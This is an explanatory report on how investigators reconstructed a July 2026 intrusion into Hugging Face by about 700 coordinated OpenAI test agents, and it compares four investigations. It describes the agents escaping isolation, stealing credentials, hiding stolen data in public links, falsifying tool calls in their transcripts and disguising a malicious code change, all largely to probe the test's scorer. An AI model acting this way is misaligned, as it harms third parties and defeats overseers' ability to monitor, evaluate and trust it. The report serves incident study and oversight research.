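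METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. In its narrower investigation at OpenAI, three researchers worked at the company for a total of six days. The company in the customer example could demand this access from its vendor only if its contract provided for it. It could still send the vendor the recorded context and the comparison between versions, and ask whether the newer version's training had changed how it handles deletions.

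### Why a cause in the weights does not settle responsibility

Suppose the investigator shows that the new model version made the deletion more likely, and that the previous version would have produced about 3 harmful runs instead of 14. By the same calculation used for the "stale" line, roughly 79 percent of the deletions would not have happened without the upgrade. But about 93 percent would not have happened without the "stale" line, and a limit of 50 deletions might have prevented every deletion that affected thousands of customers.

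These percentages add up to far more than 100 because the same deletion can depend on the model, the document and the missing limit. They therefore can't be used as shares of the blame. Liability for negligence, for example, generally depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care and whether the harm was foreseeable, as well as whether they helped cause it.

The developer's responsibility could depend on whether it knew about the problem, tested for it, warned customers or changed the model without telling them. The company that deployed the agent let it delete customer records and set no limit, so it might be responsible even if the cause lay entirely in the model's weights, particularly if the vendor had advised customers to require approval for deletions. A user who asked only for duplicates to be merged would have a strong defence, and so would an employee who wrote the "stale"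 line for human colleagues.

Contracts and laws can also assign responsibility in advance, whatever the technical cause. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had trained the models, run the agents and set their tasks. Learning whether the message board in training caused the agents' behaviour would help OpenAI decide what to fix, but would not shift responsibility to another developer, deployer or user.

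## How investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, an internal research model and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit software vulnerabilities. In the test, called ExploitGym, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. Some of their tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an internal software server, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, mostly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

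Four groups have published investigations. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anyone had connected the intrusion with OpenAI. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's investigation with Redwood Research. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* followed on 25 September. Its eight authors worked only from traces on the public internet.

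| Investigation | Evidence | Method | Main findings | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Log of about 17,600 actions | AI-assisted analysis, with actions grouped into 6,280 clusters | What the intruder reached and which credentials it took | Who ran the agents, which model they used and why they acted |
| OpenAI | Server and security logs, transcripts, training records | Work back from an alert on 19 July; AI review of millions of runs | Warning signs from the spring onward; full chain of events | Its own decisions, which it was still reviewing |
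| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message board entries, interviews | AI analysts, with spot checks by people | How many agents took part, how they cooperated and what reasons they gave | Most events before 7 July and after 13 July; experiments on the main model |
| Swarm traces | More than 80,000 reassembled pieces of code and data | Collecting and decoding public links | Attempted actions that earlier accounts left out | The agents' reasoning, and often whether an attempt worked |

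### Hugging Face's log of the intruder

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The log of the intruder's activity was too long to read quickly, so the company gave it to AI agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days, but its disclosure doesn't include the agents' error rate.

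Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the analysis. It required submitting real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before they need one.

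The company published a fuller timeline on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions on each day:

| Date | Actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

These numbers are a poor measure of the damage. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. It also quotes a statement that every destructive command sent to a cloud service used a setting that only simulates the result. An investigator who counted destructive commands without checking that setting would have greatly overstated the harm.

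The log showed what the intruder did to Hugging Face, but not who was responsible. It contained none of the agents' reasoning, and on 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model had produced the actions.

### The warnings OpenAI found in its own records

OpenAI could look much further back because it had the server logs, the transcripts and the records of the models' training. Its investigators found that an agent first wrote an unexpected file to the software server on 20 April and that the first message to other agents followed on 12 May. They also found several warnings that OpenAI's staff had seen at the time.

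| Date | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the server | Rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
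| 19 July | Unusual account activity linked to the server | Began stopping the test within six hours |

OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. It concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The alert on 19 July came almost eight days after an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's systems.

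That alert concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the companies compared their evidence on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Until then, Hugging Face knew only that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI knew only that its agents were misbehaving.

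OpenAI also estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect a different incident.

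The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings. METR and Redwood did not check OpenAI's report and had not seen it before publication.

### How METR and Redwood obtained their evidence

The three researchers who visited OpenAI, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had agreed on seven questions with the company:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
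- what happened, and in what order
- how the agents reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether ExploitGym itself contributed (OpenAI asked for this one).

The first visit, at the end of July, was supposed to be the only one. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message board entries that OpenAI had selected or reconstructed. They asked for more, and by the end of the visit had about 285 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries. They warned in their draft that evidence might still be missing, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

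Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. After reassembling the fragments, METR counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The total is over 70,000 with a few thousand more entries that were probably messages.

The transcripts included the agents' full chains of thought, which Hugging Face never had, and these showed why agents with a test to pass would attack another company. The agents had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks, but they assumed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about this scorer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers.

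### Measuring how much was missing

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways, such as by giving advice. To find out how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI found six with a more thorough search. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

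For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time OpenAI had searched for any ExploitGym agent that had used the message board, whatever it did there. METR repeated its test on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts, using 100 messages from 7 to 13 July.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
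| Found the likely agent, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the board's activity, because some stopped early and others lost a stretch when the agent's container was reset to an earlier state. With a sample of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 95 to 100 percent for finding the agent and 86 to 97 percent for finding the exact action.

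Even a perfect result would apply only to the main message board, and agents also communicated elsewhere on the server and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95 percent of the unauthorized communication on the server, and METR's searches suggest that little of it took place elsewhere.

The larger set of transcripts changed some of the findings. METR had seen the name "PHASEONE" in many messages and taken it for a stage of a project. With nearly all the transcripts, it could trace messages to their authors, and found that PHASEONE was an agent that had assigned work to many others. METR also discovered only at this stage that agents had tampered with some of the transcripts.

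The company in the customer example could use this test by taking 100 random deletions from the database's audit log and looking for the script behind each one in its saved transcripts. If it found only 30 of the scripts, it would know to look for more transcripts before drawing conclusions.

### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times with the time and computing power available. Without them, METR could not have established which agent made a discovery first, or matched events in different transcripts.

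Agents sometimes saw the real time, for example when they ran a command that displays the date. METR used these times as fixed points and spaced the messages between them evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at message 100 and 10:20 at message 140, the messages would be half a minute apart, so message 110 would be at 10:05.

The method gives wrong times when one step takes much longer than the others. If message 105 started a program that ran for 15 of those 20 minutes, message 110 would actually have come at about 10:16.

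METR tested the method by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The known times also tended to occur close together, so most tests covered the easiest parts of the transcripts.

OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. METR's estimates were correct to within a few seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the other ten, which fell between fixed points. This check is small, but the exact times came from a different source, so it supports using METR's estimates to order events that were at least several minutes apart. Estimates could still be wrong by hours near the start or end of a transcript, or where an agent rarely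 saw a clock.

### AI analysts and their errors

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed agents of their own. OpenAI gave METR the model credits it used, worth about $400,000, and raised its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

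Safety filters at first interfered with METR's analysis, as they did with Hugging Face's. OpenAI then gave METR access to the model without those filters. An investigator without the provider's help would have needed a model it could run itself, as Hugging Face did.

The AI analysts searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. They rated the examples they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. People read many of the board's messages and selected parts of the transcripts, but they could not check everything. METR describes several errors:

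- An analyst left out a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a person produced ten results, of which only three to six were genuine.
- An analyst described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it as routine work.

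METR asked a second analyst to review the last case. The second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This bias is worse than random error because it consistently makes the agents look better, and a second analyst based on the same model can repeat it.

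GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. About 5 percent of the agents used it, and the rest used the research model. METR did not notice any analyst lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. Having an unrelated model analyse a sample of the same transcripts would have provided some protection. METR could also have added transcripts with known contents to see what the analysts missed.

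METR tested its coverage and its times against known answers, so those findings deserve more trust than its figures on motives, which come from analysts' labels that nobody had time to inspect closely. In a group of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the analysts labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. The general pattern is probably right, since many of the quoted chains of thought support it, but the exact number could easily be wrong.

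### Altered transcripts

Agents had falsified tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts, so investigators needed to check the transcripts against other sources, such as Hugging Face's log, to avoid reporting actions that never happened or omitting real ones.

The cases METR found were small, obvious tests. It looked for subtler changes and found none, but it notes that successful tampering could be invisible in a transcript. If agents had progressed to more ambitious attempts, METR would have expected to see some of medium difficulty. This is reasonable, but it depends on the same AI analysts noticing those attempts, and their first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed the false results either.

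Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator access to the server. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. It considered major changes unlikely but had no transcripts from the days just before the copy.

### Why nobody could question the main model

OpenAI secured the research model's weights by 23 July and stopped all use of the model on 25 July, four days before METR's first visit. It told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", a restriction that also applied to OpenAI's own researchers. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just led an intrusion, but it meant that METR could study only what the model had already written.

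METR therefore couldn't use counterfactual resampling. With access to the model, an investigator could have restarted an agent from the moment it discovered the message board and compared how often it joined the attack with and without one of these changes:

- giving the agent a task that was possible to solve
- removing the messages from other agents
- telling the agent that no scorer would read its transcript.

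The original transcripts are a weak substitute. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. But these agents were reading one another's messages, so the incident is closer to one observation than to 533. If an early message had discouraged the attack, hundreds of them might have behaved differently.

METR could have run such tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results might not have applied to the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent.

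OpenAI published some relevant comparisons. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board. OpenAI assigned the budgets, so this is better evidence of cause than a difference that arose during the runs, but agents that worked longer also had more time to find the board. In another experiment, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and harness from its coding product could reduce attempts to break into other systems to less than 1 percent of their previous rate, but the report doesn't name the model used. OpenAI has kept the research model's weights, so it could still allow tests of that model in a sealed environment.

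### What strangers found on the public internet

Three of the people who wrote *Swarm traces* run a startup called Parse. On 11 September, they learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking for other traces, they found a dozen public links, each containing a fragment of code followed by the identifier of the next link. They put the fragments together and got a script for examining Hugging Face's internal network. Another set of links mentioned OpenAI's software server.

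The team scanned millions of links that the same service had created during the attack. The agents had used hundreds of different formats, and sometimes the key to one encrypted file was hidden in another set of links. In about two weeks, the team reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and data.

Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched what it had found in its own investigation. It said it already had the same files and had revoked the credentials in them, but it hadn't known about these links, which had stayed public for more than two months. An investigator can therefore have a copy of a stolen secret without knowing everywhere it is available.

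Swarm traces reports, for example, that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test. OpenAI had already written that agents accessed the company's messaging platform. METR had inferred the agents' motives from their chains of thought, and the new detail supports its conclusion with evidence from the code that agents tried to run.

A saved script can show what an agent attempted, but not always whether the attempt succeeded. The links also contained no chains of thought. The figure of 700 agents at the start of the Swarm traces report presumably comes from METR and is not a separate count.

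### Where the accounts agree and conflict

OpenAI and METR published separate timelines of the main events. All times are in UTC.

| Event | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start the main message board, 8 July | 16:01 | About 23:00 |
| An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | 09:41 | About 09:40 |
| Hugging Face's systems first disclose internal data, 11 July | 04:38 | About 04:40 |
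| An agent first runs a command on those systems, 11 July | 16:07 | About 16:00 |

The seven-hour difference in the first row probably comes from different definitions. According to METR, the agent that started the board discovered how to create entries seven hours before it posted its first message to other agents. OpenAI's time would fit one of the agent's early test entries.

The close match between the two timelines is reassuring, but they are not fully independent, because both rely on OpenAI's records and METR took some technical details from the companies' accounts. Agreement with Hugging Face's log is stronger evidence. The log shows the most actions on 11 July, the day METR found the most messages on the board, and both the log and the board show the attack ending on 13 July.

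OpenAI's and METR's accounts still conflict on two points. OpenAI says the agent found 14 valid Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while METR says it found two. Neither explains the difference. OpenAI also says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found falsified results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different log, but the reports don't establish that.

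The figures for impossible tasks also differ. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 22 percent of the tasks (198 of 898). Both figures can be right if models sometimes reached a correct answer in an unintended way.

### How one agent became about 700

Early press reports gave the impression that there was a single agent. Axios' headline on 20 July was *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), and on 29 July Fortune was still describing what "the agent" had done.

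Hugging Face's first disclosure was more careful, describing an "autonomous agent framework" that operated through a swarm of short-lived machines. The company could not count the agents because its log recorded actions, and an agent can use many machines or share one with other agents.

METR could count the agents because each run had its own transcript. Its figure of about 700 includes agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems directly and those whose work clearly helped, such as by searching for exposed credentials. A stricter definition would give a smaller number. The agents were separate runs of two models, so the figure doesn't mean 700 different AI systems independently decided to attack.

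Hugging Face's first guesses about the source were wrong too. It suggested that the attacker might be using a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or a downloadable model that had none. The models' developer was running them itself, with some safeguards turned off, to measure what they could do. Hugging Face had presented its guesses only as possibilities, which made them easy to correct.

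### Objections about scope and redaction

Critics said the METR and Redwood investigation was too small and too narrow. Almost all the evidence came from one week, and the seven questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. The questions also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident.

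METR lists these limits itself and does not claim to have answered the questions they exclude. OpenAI told METR that it chose 26 June as the start date because agents first gained administrator access to the server that day, and 13 July as the end date because that was the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Those dates are sensible for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but they leave out most of the warnings that OpenAI missed and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR also points out that OpenAI invited it back twice and gave it much more data than at first, which weakens the suggestion that the company was trying to hide the attack itself.

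The other main objection was that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, so METR had to paraphrase others. It also removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model. Some critics argued that an investigation cannot be independent if the company being investigated can edit the report, provides the computing credits and decides whether to invite the investigators again.

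METR replies that it took no payment beyond the credits and had agreed in advance that it could describe the scope and terms of its work. The report opens with a statement that, apart from the disclosed removals, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This gives readers some protection, since METR could have refused to make the statement if OpenAI had removed something crucial. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

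METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. This admission makes the report more credible, but it also supports the critics' point that letting a company decide whether to grant access can affect what investigators write.

Swarm traces is based on evidence that could be collected without OpenAI's permission. It still omits credentials, personal data and, at Hugging Face's request, details of that company's infrastructure and users. Its independence from OpenAI also left it with much less information, since it had no transcripts and no way to ask OpenAI's staff how their systems worked.

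### What remains unknown

It is still unclear what role earlier message boards played in training. Outsiders cannot check much of OpenAI's account of the spring because METR saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt its server on 6 July. They also cannot check much of its account of 19 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Public traces may also remain undiscovered. *Swarm traces* reports that its researchers had not decoded everything they collected, and that they found their first links by following up an unrelated discovery about their own product.

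It is also unclear how far the intrusion would have gone if the agents had kept running. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. The 11 agents that METR's analysts considered the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that day. METR thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down, because they had not been discussing an approaching limit. OpenAI ran the test and may have records that would explain the shutdown, but it did not mention the shutdown in its report.
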